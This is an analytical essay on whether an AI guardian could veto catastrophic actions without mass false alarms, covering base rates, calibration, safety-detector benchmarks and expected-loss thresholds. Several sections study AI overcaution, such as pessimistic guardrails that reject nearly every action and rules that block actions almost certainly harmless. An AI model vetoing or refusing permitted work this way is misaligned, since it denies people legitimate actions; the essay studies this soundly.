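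AI systems have improved rapidly in live forecasting competitions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI systems with ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus. A score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, a gap too small to show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual AI system. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

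In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because AI had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the competition results support his new view.

Still, forecasting differs from mathematics in ways that matter for a guardian. A proof contains everything needed to check it, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and learn from each within minutes. A forecaster has to wait to see what happens, and some of the relevant facts may not exist yet when the forecast is made. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out that social systems are predictable only up to a limit, and that nobody knows where that limit is. AI systems may have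 matched the best human forecasters because both are close to the limit, or they may still have room to improve beyond human level.

Some of the guardian's work is more like mathematics than political forecasting. Whether a genetic sequence would produce a working virus is a hard technical question, but the answer doesn't depend on anyone's future choices. The guardian might become extremely accurate at answering such questions while remaining only somewhat better than people at judging who would use the virus.

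The guardian also has to make a harder kind of forecast than forecasting competitions usually test. It has to predict what would happen if it allowed an action, and whether the action would be the cause. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at "if" questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at "if" questions.

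Causes are even harder to identify. A laboratory might tend to request dangerous viruses after an outbreak has begun, so its requests would predict epidemics without causing them. The institute is using *Freeciv* to test whether AI can tell the difference. In this strategy game, researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing, and play on many times. A guardian couldn't do this with the real world, so it would have to rely on its own simulations, and any error in them would carry over into its vetoes.

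### How could anyone confirm such accuracy?

Even if a guardian were accurate enough, people would want evidence of its accuracy before giving it a veto. If its true false alarm rate is f, the chance that it approves all of n harmless actions is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at one in a million, this chance falls to 5% when n is about 3 million. So approving 3 million harmless actions without a false veto would be evidence, at 95% confidence, that the guardian's rate is below one in a million. If it made one false veto, the trial would need about 4.7 million harmless actions to support the same conclusion.

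Testing the guardian on three million actions is feasible. Testers could run it in the background without letting it block anybody, as Anthropic did with one of its misuse filters. They could then see what the flagged actions led to, but only by letting all of them proceed, including any that the guardian correctly predicted would end civilisation.

The trial would also have to resemble the guardian's real work. Testing it on three million decisions about breakfast would not show how well it judges virology experiments. If it has a false belief about an experiment that only one laboratory performs, a random sample of decisions will probably miss the error. Measuring false vetoes per year would require far more evidence. If human choices would cause one catastrophe per thousand years, showing with 95% confidence that false vetoes are no more frequent would take about 3,000 years of watching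 the whole world without a false veto.

The hit rate is also hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that it is above 99%, the guardian would have to catch 299 catastrophes in a row, all of them simulated because there are no real ones to use. A guardian that passed this test might still be poor at spotting disasters its designers hadn't thought of.

### Why benchmarks flatter a detector

Designers usually fill a test with harmful cases because they would otherwise need an enormous number of harmless ones to measure the hit rate. In *PreAct-Bench*, for example, half the plans are harmful, so a program that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667. The smallest language model in the test, Qwen3-0.6B, got exactly that score in every subject area when it answered without reasoning first, and beat the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.613.

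The benchmark's creators corrected for this by recalculating precision as if only 8% of cases were harmful. They took that figure from earlier research on malicious chatbot queries of all kinds, and acknowledge that it only roughly approximates how often an AI agent misbehaves. Their example is a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate. The table extends this example to rarer harms.

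| Share of cases that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 8% | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0009% |

Gemma 3 27B was one of the best models by F1, but when 8% of the plans were harmful, only 35% of its flags were correct. Based on its published error rates, that share would be about 86% if half the plans were harmful. The researchers called a model informative if it caught at least three quarters of the harmful plans and at least 70% of its flags were correct. No model they tested met both requirements.

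GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100%, but it missed 31% of the harmful plans. Its perfect precision also doesn't establish that its false alarm rate is zero, because the benchmark contains only about 500 harmless plans, and a detector with a false alarm rate as high as 0.6% could classify them all correctly. At that rate, if one plan in a million were harmful, only about 0.01% of the detector's flags would be correct.

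### Estimating failures too rare to find

Developers might be able to learn about very rare errors without waiting for them to happen. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an attempt to do this for AI systems that must never cause a catastrophe. Its example is an engineering assistant that might suggest a doomsday device in response to some very unusual request. Testers normally search for requests that make such a system fail, but they might not find one even in billions of attempts.

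The researchers want to calculate the probability of failure from the system's internal structure instead. Suppose the assistant fails only when twenty internal features are active at once, and each is active on one request in a hundred. If the features are independent, the chance of failure is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The researchers can calculate this without observing any failures.

Real networks are far more complicated. One proposed method represents the activity in each layer with bell curves and calculates how it passes from layer to layer, ending with a probability of failure. Another splits the activity into separate features and treats them as independent. The researchers are optimistic about the approach, but in their experiments so far it hasn't beaten importance sampling, an established technique that draws extra samples where failures are more likely and then corrects for the oversampling.

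Assuming independence is risky here for the same reason it is with clues. If one strange request in a million activated all twenty features together, the true chance of failure would be at least one in a million. An estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰, which assumes the features are independent, would be too low by a factor of more than 10³³.

In principle, the same methods could estimate how often a guardian vetoes harmless actions. The Alignment Research Center's plan needs a second program that recognises a catastrophic suggestion, which its researchers don't yet know how to build. A guardian's testers would need a program that recognises a false veto, which would require it to distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones. Anyone who had such a program could use it instead of the guardian, unless it was too slow or expensive to run on every action.

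## Would a guardian that knows the base rate still raise false alarms?

A guardian that knows the base rate could still raise false alarms. One objection to the base-rate argument is that it describes a human weakness, since Kahneman's participants forgot about the farmers and many physicians misread positive tests. A superintelligence would know Bayes' theorem and would probably never mistake a 99% hit rate for a 99% chance of catastrophe. But it can estimate every risk correctly and still veto actions that are probably harmless.

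### What calibration guarantees

Suppose the guardian is calibrated, so that its probabilities match frequencies. For example, 1% of the actions it rates as having a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would cause one. Its probabilities therefore already account for the base rate.

When a calibrated guardian vetoes an action with probability p of catastrophe, the veto has a 1 − p chance of being a false alarm. The guardian's precision is therefore the average probability of catastrophe among the actions it vetoes, and it can't be lower than the veto threshold. If the guardian vetoes only actions above 50%, at least half its vetoes will be correct. If it vetoes everything above 1%, as many as 99% of its vetoes could be false alarms, and it could predict that rate in advance.

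A high threshold makes vetoes reliable, but a guardian with imperfect evidence will then miss most catastrophes. The table shows this for a calibrated guardian with a d′ of 4, when one action in a million is catastrophic.

| Vetoes actions with a probability above | Catastrophes stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 75% |
| 1% | 38% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.1% |

The guardian has the same knowledge and reasons correctly in every row. Only the threshold changes, and the best threshold depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than a mistaken veto.

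No method of judging avoids this trade-off. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines tools for predicting violent crime, shows that the base rate limits precision in the same way for a neural network and a person. In Broward County, Florida, where the base rate was 17.3%, a flag needed a likelihood ratio of about 4.8 to be right half the time, but the risk tool COMPAS reached only about 4.3.

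A guardian could also be well calibrated on ordinary questions but badly wrong about rare events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark that tests forecasts of simulated worlds, cites research showing that calibration on general questions carries over poorly to rare events. A forecaster whose 30% predictions come true 30% of the time might still give a probability of one in 10,000 to events that happen one time in a million.

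### Do language models neglect base rates?

Older models neglected base rates, which leads to false alarms when catastrophes are rare. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did so about as often as people do. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) gave several OpenAI models a task that economists had already given to people. A random procedure, such as a die roll, picks one of two bingo cages with different mixes of balls, and each cage's chance of being picked is its base rate. The participant sees some balls from the chosen cage and has to work out which cage it is.

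GPT-3.5 often ignored the die. GPT-4 generally used Bayes' theorem but made algebra mistakes. GPT-4o did slightly better than the human participants, and o1 was close to perfect. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend on ten psychology questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models a set of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. They separately asked for a decision, given how bad each kind of mistake would be. Newer models with reasoning switched on, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no errors when the cases had at most one feature to consider. With three or five features, errors appeared, mainly in the probabilities.

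With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the researchers told it the probability. A guardian could therefore have accurate probabilities and still veto actions it should allow. All the correct probabilities in the main test lay between 2% and 98%, so the results don't show how well these models handle a probability as low as one in a million.

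Weaker models still ignore base rates. In an example from *DIAG* (2026), machine A makes 60% of a factory's items and machine B makes 40%. Of A's items, 5% are defective, compared with 3% of B's. Asked for the chance that a defective item came from A, a model ignored how much each machine produced and answered 5/8 (62.5%) instead of 5/7 (71.4%). That error is small, but if A made only 1% of the items, the same shortcut would still give 62.5%, and the correct answer would be 1.7%.

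Models can also respond to a base rate but give it the wrong weight. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six small open-weight models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The question stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Raising the share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text, which adds about 2.8 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Before the training that turns them into assistants, the models' log-odds shifted by only 6% to 51% of that amount. Afterwards, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount. Gemma 3 4B's shift fell by almost half when the sentence stating the base rate gave the share of human texts first.

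*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied searches for promising biochemical candidates and found that every model overreacted to new data. The models seemed to discard most of their prior beliefs after seeing the first results. A guardian that did the same would start with a sensible base rate but abandon it after the first suspicious purchase.

Social norms can complicate the use of base rates too. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a puzzle about a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models combined the base rates with new evidence about as well as people did. But they condemned a person who had reasoned the same way, and did so more strongly than human participants had. A guardian might be similarly inconsistent about base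 rates that seem prejudiced.

The experiments support the objection for short problems that supply the base rate, but a guardian would have to find the base rate itself. *MoBayes* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, acting as a doctor, did much worse on rare diseases than on common ones. The researchers attribute this to language models giving too much probability to diseases that appear often in medical text. Catastrophes are also rare, but novelists and journalists write about them far more often than they happen, so a guardian that learned its base rate from text could easily set it too high.

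### Training on staged catastrophes

Designers have no real catastrophes to train a guardian on, so they would have to stage some. If they use equal numbers of staged catastrophes and harmless actions, the base rate of catastrophes in the training data will be 50%.

Consider a guardian that weighs evidence correctly but wrongly starts from even odds of catastrophe. If it gives an action a 99% chance of catastrophe, the odds have moved from 1 to 1 to 99 to 1, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 99. In a world where one action in a million is catastrophic, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 999,999, a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

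The correction is simple. If q is the guardian's probability, π₀ is the share of catastrophes in its training data, and π is the real base rate, then

corrected odds = q / (1 − q) × (1 − π₀) / π₀ × π / (1 − π)

The middle factor removes the base rate of the training data, and the last factor puts in the real one. With evenly mixed training data and a real base rate of one in a million, the correction subtracts 13.8 from the log-odds of every action. This leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so the correction has the same effect as a stricter threshold.

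| Guardian's probability after training on an even mix | Corrected, base rate 1 in 10,000 | Corrected, base rate 1 in a million | Corrected, base rate 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 99.99% | 50% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 99.9999% | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |

The columns show why the formula fails if nobody knows the real base rate. When a guardian trained on an even mix gives 99.9999%, the corrected probability of catastrophe can be close to 1 or close to 0, depending on the base rate the designers choose. Righetti's range for attacks by lone individuals spans a factor of 70. If π were equally uncertain, a small corrected probability would be uncertain by the same factor.

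A guardian that estimates the base rate by counting its own vetoes can get it wrong, because the count includes false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) examines this problem for online posts that break a platform's rules. If 0.1% of posts break a rule, and the AI that labels them has a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate, the share of posts it flags is about 90% higher than the true share. Anyone who knows both error rates exactly can correct for this, but measuring a very low false alarm rate takes a large number of posts that people have confirmed are harmless.

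The error is far larger for the guardian in the million-action example, which makes about 1,001 vetoes. If it estimated the base rate by counting its own vetoes, it would get 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times too high. It would then calculate that about half its vetoes were correct, when only one in a thousand was.

Even an accurate base rate may be the wrong one for a particular case. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) discusses software that identifies the language of a text. Suppose 40% of all texts are in English and one in a million is in some rare language. A text that fits the rare language a hundred times better than English would still be classified as English, by odds of 4,000 to 1. That would be a poor conclusion if the text came from a village where everyone speaks the rare language. Likewise, a guardian that used the average risk of all human actions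 would greatly underestimate the risk from a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses.

The formula also assumes that staged catastrophes look like real ones. If the guardian has learned to recognise signs of staging rather than danger, its likelihood ratio of 99 is wrong, and changing the base rate won't correct it.

The way people judge a guardian could make it even more alarmist. *ForecastBench-Sim* cites a finding that scoring forecasters only on cases where an extreme event happened rewards those who overstate its probability. People could easily score a guardian this way, because a missed catastrophe is the only kind of result they can recognise.

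In the epidemic forecasts in *Is Capability a Liability?*, the more capable models' high-end forecasts were better when growth continued to extreme levels but worse in the more common cases when it didn't. Someone who looked only at the disasters would conclude that the more capable models were better forecasters. Models don't always forecast too high, though. In the simulated worlds of *ForecastBench-Sim*, their high-end forecasts were too low over longer periods.

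### Trusting the most pessimistic theory

Designers might also make a guardian overestimate danger on purpose. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a program that rejects an AI agent's action if the chance of harm is too high. The paper compares the problem to a committee of wise people with different theories of the world, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates could hide a danger that only one member sees. If the committee always acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate.

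Suppose one theory is 90% likely to be right and gives an action a one-in-a-million risk, while another is 10% likely to be right and gives it a 20% risk. The calibrated estimate is the weighted average, about 2%. The pessimistic guardrail uses the higher estimate, 20%. If it rejects anything above 10%, it will stop an action that a calibrated guardrail with the same threshold would allow.

A setting called α determines which theories are plausible enough to count. A theory counts if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. Only the most probable theory counts when α is 1, and less probable theories are included as α approaches 0.

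Bengio and colleagues tested this on an "exploding bandit", a simulated gambling machine with ten possible actions. Each action pays a random reward that depends partly on hidden settings. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, but ends early if a reward exceeds a limit and the machine explodes. The agent seeks high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. It learns about the hidden settings from the rewards it receives. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared the pessimistic guardrail with one that averaged over the theories and one that was given the true settings.

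With α close to 1, the pessimistic guardrail rarely rejected anything, and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, it tended to overestimate harm, so it rejected almost every action even when the researchers let it accept fairly high risks. There were few explosions but little reward. With α in between, it performed much like the guardrail that averaged.

The machine has 1,024 possible combinations of hidden settings, all equally likely at the start. The theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the true combination always counts only if α is below about 1 in 20,000. A theory with a probability of only about 1 in 20,000 could then block an action.

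Explosions were common in this experiment, so it can't show how many vetoes would be false if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million. Risk estimates could be distorted much more at that rate. An estimate of a true 50% risk can be at most double the real figure, because it can't exceed 100%, but a far-fetched theory can raise an estimate from one in a million to one in ten.

The researchers list this overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. The researchers ask whether anyone can prove a limit on how much this would hamper the agent. They suggest, as one approach, having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. That would help a guardian with familiar actions, but less with new experiments, because nobody has yet shown those to be safe.

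Pessimism of this kind is also harder to see than a low threshold. A calibrated guardian that vetoes an action at a 1% chance of harm can tell people that the action is 99% likely to be harmless. If the guardian gives only its most pessimistic estimate, people can't tell how much of the figure reflects danger and how much reflects caution.

### Reacting to a rise in the odds

A later design leaves the probabilities undistorted and puts the caution in a separate rule. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that only makes predictions. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions, so it should have no incentive to distort them. A guardrail uses these predictions to screen each answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with withholding it, by at least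 a threshold, also called α.

Suppose releasing an answer would raise the risk of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a million. The odds rise a thousandfold, so the log-odds rise by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A rise from 10% to 99.1% increases the log-odds by the same amount.

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Rise in log-odds | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 6.9 | about 1 in a million |
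| 10% | 99.1% | 6.9 | 89 percentage points |
| 1 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 1.1 | 2 in a billion |
| 50% | 60% | 0.4 | 10 percentage points |

With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would withhold the answer in the third row and release the one in the fourth, even though the fourth adds 50 million times as much risk. The subtraction cancels the starting level of risk and leaves only the factor by which the odds grow, so the decision rule discards the base rate that the predictor took into account. A guardian that used this rule for vetoes could be perfectly calibrated and still stop an action that was 99.9999% likely to be harmless.

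Relative increases in risk are worth watching. Nobody can reliably estimate a risk of one in a billion, so a thousandfold increase may be a better warning sign than the probability itself. Small increases can also add up, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of individually acceptable answers could together create a large risk.

The result also depends on a small probability floor, whose value the paper doesn't specify. To avoid infinite log-odds, the design replaces any probability below the floor with the floor itself. If the floor is one in a million, the guardrail treats one in a billion as one in a million, so it detects no rise and releases the answer. With a floor of one in a trillion, it detects the full log-odds rise of 6.9.

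The paper's safety theorem limits only the chance that training produces a predictor that lets too much harm through. It measures harm against a system that withholds every answer, so a guardrail that did the same would pass perfectly. The researchers assume that withholding is safe and acknowledge that cases where it carries its own risks need separate analysis. A guardian's decision whether to veto vaccine research would be such a case.

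### Picking out the most alarming estimates

A guardian can overestimate the danger of the actions it vetoes even if its estimates are correct on average. For example, a guardian might screen 900 projects, of which 300 have a 1% risk of catastrophe, 300 a 2% risk and 300 a 3% risk. Its estimates are one percentage point too high for a third of each group, correct for a third, and one point too low for a third.

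| Guardian's estimate | Number of projects | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100 | 3% |
| 3% | 200 | 2.5% |
| 2% | 300 | 2% |
| 1% | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0% | 100 | 1% |

If the guardian vetoes every project with an estimate of at least 3%, it stops 300 projects. The estimates for those projects add up to ten expected catastrophes, but the true expected number is eight. An estimate can be high because the project is dangerous or because the guardian overestimated the risk, and choosing the highest estimates selects for both. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse because it also affects anyone who picks the option with the best estimated result and is then disappointed.

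The remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the base rate, which here is the average risk of 2%:

shrunk estimate = base rate + k × (estimate − base rate)

Here k is the variance of the true risks divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. In the example the two variances are equal, so k is one half. An estimate of 4% shrinks to 3%, and an estimate of 3% shrinks to 2.5%, matching the true averages in the table. If the errors had nine times the variance of the true risks, k would be 0.1, and an estimate of 4% would shrink to 2.2%.

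A guardian that screens everyday life would need to shrink its estimates heavily, because nearly all the actions it sees have almost the same tiny risk and most of the differences between its estimates are noise. But a fixed k would also shrink the estimate for the rare catastrophic action, so the guardian would need the full Bayesian calculation, which gives more weight to stronger evidence. A calibrated guardian has in effect already done this calculation, so the optimizer's curse is a problem for systems that act on raw estimates.

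The curse is worse for a guardian that uses many models and acts on the most alarming prediction. If each of 100 models has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, at least one of them will raise a false alarm for 9.5% of harmless actions. The guardrail that relies on the most pessimistic theory makes the same kind of selection by design.

Forecasts of ordinary events suggest that the base rate often deserves a lot of weight. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six language models on questions from prediction markets, without internet access. The best model barely beat a rule that always gave the base rate as its answer. The researchers could calculate that base rate from how past questions had turned out, but a guardian's designers have no such record of catastrophes. If they set the base rate a thousand times too high, shrinking the guardian's estimates toward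 it would raise the estimates for harmless actions.

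## Can it be right to block mostly harmless actions?

A veto that is probably mistaken can still be worth making. People insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down, because a fire would cost them far more than the premiums. A guardian can choose its threshold by similar reasoning, but this can lead it to make millions of false vetoes for each catastrophe it stops. Some people accept that result, and others think it shows that the reasoning leaves something out.

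### The threshold that minimises expected loss

Let B be the cost of a false veto and L the cost of a catastrophe, in the same units. Suppose an action has a probability p of causing a catastrophe. If the guardian allows it, the expected loss is pL. If the guardian vetoes it, the expected loss is (1 − p)B, because we count a cost only when the veto is a false alarm. The veto is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)B, or

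p > B / (B + L)

If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a false veto, the threshold for blocking an action is a 1% chance of catastrophe. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold is about one in a million. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) gives the same rule for any task with two kinds of error, such as detecting credit card fraud.

A correct veto does some harm too, because it stops somebody from doing what they wanted. If that harm is also B, the threshold becomes B/L, which is almost the same when L is much larger than B.

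The guardian can also apply the rule directly to its evidence. By Bayes' theorem, it should veto when the likelihood ratio is greater than

(1 − π) / π × B / L

The first factor is the prior odds against catastrophe, so the guardian needs stronger evidence when catastrophes are rare. The second factor reduces the evidence needed when a catastrophe would be much worse than a false veto. The table shows the effect for a guardian with a d′ of 4 and a base rate of one in a million.

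| L divided by B | Likelihood ratio needed | Harmless actions vetoed | Catastrophes stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 61% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 1 | 2.3% | 98% | 0.004% |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 39% | 99.99% | 0.0003% |

In the last row, the guardian vetoes an action even if the evidence is 500 times more probable for a harmless action than for a catastrophic one. It also vetoes any action it has no evidence about, because the base rate of one in a million is above the threshold of one in a billion. This default veto applies whenever L/B is greater than about 1/π. Banning every action would then lose less value than allowing every action, so the guardian's job is to pick out the few that are safe enough to permit.

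### A guardian that breaks even

Suppose a guardian screens a billion actions a year and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that human choices would have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that a catastrophe is a billion times as bad as a false veto.

The guardian makes about a million false vetoes a year, which cause a total loss of a million times B. If it catches nearly every catastrophe, it prevents an expected loss of 0.1% of L a year, which is also a million times B. The losses it causes and prevents are therefore roughly equal. But it stops a catastrophe only once in a thousand years on average, and in that time it makes about a billion false vetoes.

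A guardian is better than no guardian if L/B is greater than the number of false vetoes it makes for each catastrophe it stops, where L is the loss from a catastrophe and B is the benefit of a harmless action. A precision of one in a billion therefore doesn't by itself show that a guardian is worse than none. The answer depends on L and B, and their plausible values vary enormously.

A catastrophe that just meets Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population kills about 1.2 billion people. For catastrophes of that size, the guardian in the example saves an expected 1.2 million lives a year. Its false vetoes would cancel out that benefit if each one were as bad as 1.2 deaths.

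| Average cost of a false veto | Yearly cost of false vetoes | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 lives | 1,000 lives | about 1.2 million lives saved |
| 1.2 lives | 1.2 million lives | breaks even |
| 10 lives | 10 million lives | 8.8 million lives lost |

A false veto that delays a DNA order by a week probably does much less than a thousandth of the harm of one death. But a few very harmful vetoes could account for most of the average harm. If one false veto in a thousand stopped a medicine that would have saved 10,000 people, the average loss would be 10 lives per false veto, even if the other 999 did no harm.

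Changing L has just as large an effect. Bostrom's definition also includes a fall of more than half in world GDP for over a decade. If world GDP is about $110 trillion a year, such a fall would cost at least $550 trillion. If L is $550 trillion, the guardian breaks even when a false veto costs $550,000. The yearly risk of 0.1% is also uncertain. If it were 0.01%, each of these break-even costs would be a tenth as large.

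### The average veto and the marginal veto

A guardian whose vetoes do as much harm as good overall is probably using the wrong threshold. That total combines vetoes based on strong evidence with vetoes based on weak evidence, but the right threshold depends on whether the marginal veto, the one with the weakest evidence, does more good than harm.

In the bell-curve model, a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a hit rate of 99% correspond to a d′ of about 5.4. The average veto in the example stops a catastrophe about one time in a billion. A veto just above the threshold does so about eight times in a trillion, so its expected loss is more than 100 times its expected benefit. The guardian would do much better with the same evidence if it stopped making such vetoes.

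| | Original threshold | Loss-minimising threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.0034% |
| Hit rate | 99% | 92% |
| False vetoes per year | 1 million | 34,000 |
| Expected loss prevented per year | 990,000 B | 924,000 B |
| Cost of false vetoes per year | 1,000,000 B | 34,000 B |
| False vetoes per catastrophe stopped | 1 billion | 37 million |

With the stricter threshold, the guardian prevents about 27 times as much loss as it causes, even though it makes 37 million false vetoes for each catastrophe it stops.

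Precision alone can't show whether the threshold is right. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) illustrate this with police searches in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. In their example, officers search any driver who has at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. Drivers in one group have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and drivers in another have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches therefore succeed 75% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, although the threshold is the same. Similarly, a few obvious attackers could give a guardian respectable precision even if it also makes many marginal vetoes that do more harm than good.

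### Accepting low precision

The philosopher Huw Price defends the general idea behind the rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He quotes another philosopher, Heather Douglas, on how hospitals and courts already apply this idea. Emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones.

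One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Suppose postponing a launch is a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and crew. Postponing is then the better choice if the risk is above about 0.1%, which it is by the engineers' estimate but not by management's figure.

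Price argues that people should take improbable disasters seriously. Doing so usually burdens people much less than forcibly stopping them would. For example, a patient who turns out not to have had a heart attack gets some tests and goes home. A small probability of disaster may justify an investigation even when it is too low to justify a veto.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses a version of this reasoning. It asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response to all of them. It describes some tasks as so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. A model that followed this advice could refuse 999,999 harmless users for every harmful one. The constitution considers other tasks acceptable even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the possible damage is small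 or the benefit to everyone else is large. It also warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, which means that B isn't zero.

Bostrom considers applying such reasoning to imprisonment. If mass destruction became easy, he writes, governments might jail people in advance whenever "some set of unreliable indicators" suggested more than a 1% chance that they would try to destroy a city or worse.

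The expected-loss rule would justify detaining people at probabilities of attack far below 1%, though even a 1% threshold sounds ruthless. A 1% threshold minimises expected loss only if an attack is 99 times as bad as a wrongful detention. An attack on a large city might kill a million people. If a wrongful detention is no worse than a death, and every attempt succeeds, the loss-minimising threshold is at most about one in a million.

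Bostrom's other figure, a hundred innocent people jailed for every genuine plotter, is an average over all detainees. The 1% threshold is the lowest probability of being a plotter at which someone would be jailed, so calibrated authorities who used it would jail fewer than 99 innocent people per plotter, and perhaps far fewer.

Bostrom expects the public to strongly support the hundred-to-one policy after several cities are destroyed, but he doesn't say that the public would be right. He doesn't reach an overall verdict on whether the benefits of much stronger policing and global governance outweigh their dangers, which include helping despots suppress rebellion. Public support after an attack would be weak evidence that the policy was right, because frightened people may overestimate the danger and most won't expect to be among the innocent people in jail.

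He also mentions milder measures. Governments could keep people they only weakly suspect away from the necessary equipment and materials, or require only people on a list to wear the surveillance tags. Mistakes do less harm under these measures, so they can be reasonable at probabilities too low to justify prison.

### The wrong done to innocent people

Criminal law, by contrast, traditionally treats a false alarm as worse than a miss. In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) explains how later scholars turned this ratio into a threshold for conviction. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the expected-loss formula implies that a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is at least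 10/11, or about 91%.

The psychologist John Monahan suggested that the ratio might be reversed for crimes that haven't happened yet. He wrote that it might be better for ten harmless people to spend three days in an institution than for one dangerous person to go free and kill someone in that time. With the ratio reversed, the formula gives a threshold of 9%.

A court's threshold for conviction doesn't determine how many mistakes of each kind it will make. DeKay's *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) criticises the common belief that a 91% threshold leads to ten false acquittals for each false conviction. If a court with that threshold tries a hundred defendants, each 95% likely to be guilty, it convicts them all. On average, five innocent people are convicted and no guilty person is acquitted.

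Jellema tries to choose a threshold for an imaginary sanction that sends repeat violent offenders to a treatment facility for up to two years. If a missed offender is ten times as bad as a needless detention, and a correct detention also does some harm, the threshold is about 10%. Jellema considers this far too low and instead treats a needless detention as 70% as bad as a missed offender, which raises the threshold to about 50%. The method is to adjust the estimates of harm and the threshold until both seem reasonable. This may work for courts, where people have a sense of what threshold is reasonable. It would be much harder for a guardian, because few people have any intuition about whether one in a million or one in a billion is the right threshold for stopping an experiment.

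People also disagree widely about how bad each kind of error is. Jellema cites a survey about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought that one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain somebody who needed it, while the median doctor thought that one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. By the formula, the patients' threshold would be 99.3% and the doctors' 12.5%. A guardian's designers might make B too small for the same reason that the doctors' threshold was so low, which is that they would mostly be restricting other people.

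Those who do ask the people affected tend to get high values for B. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers suggest that even short stays in jail do grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention before trial, and that no existing risk assessment tool can identify the people who pose such a risk.

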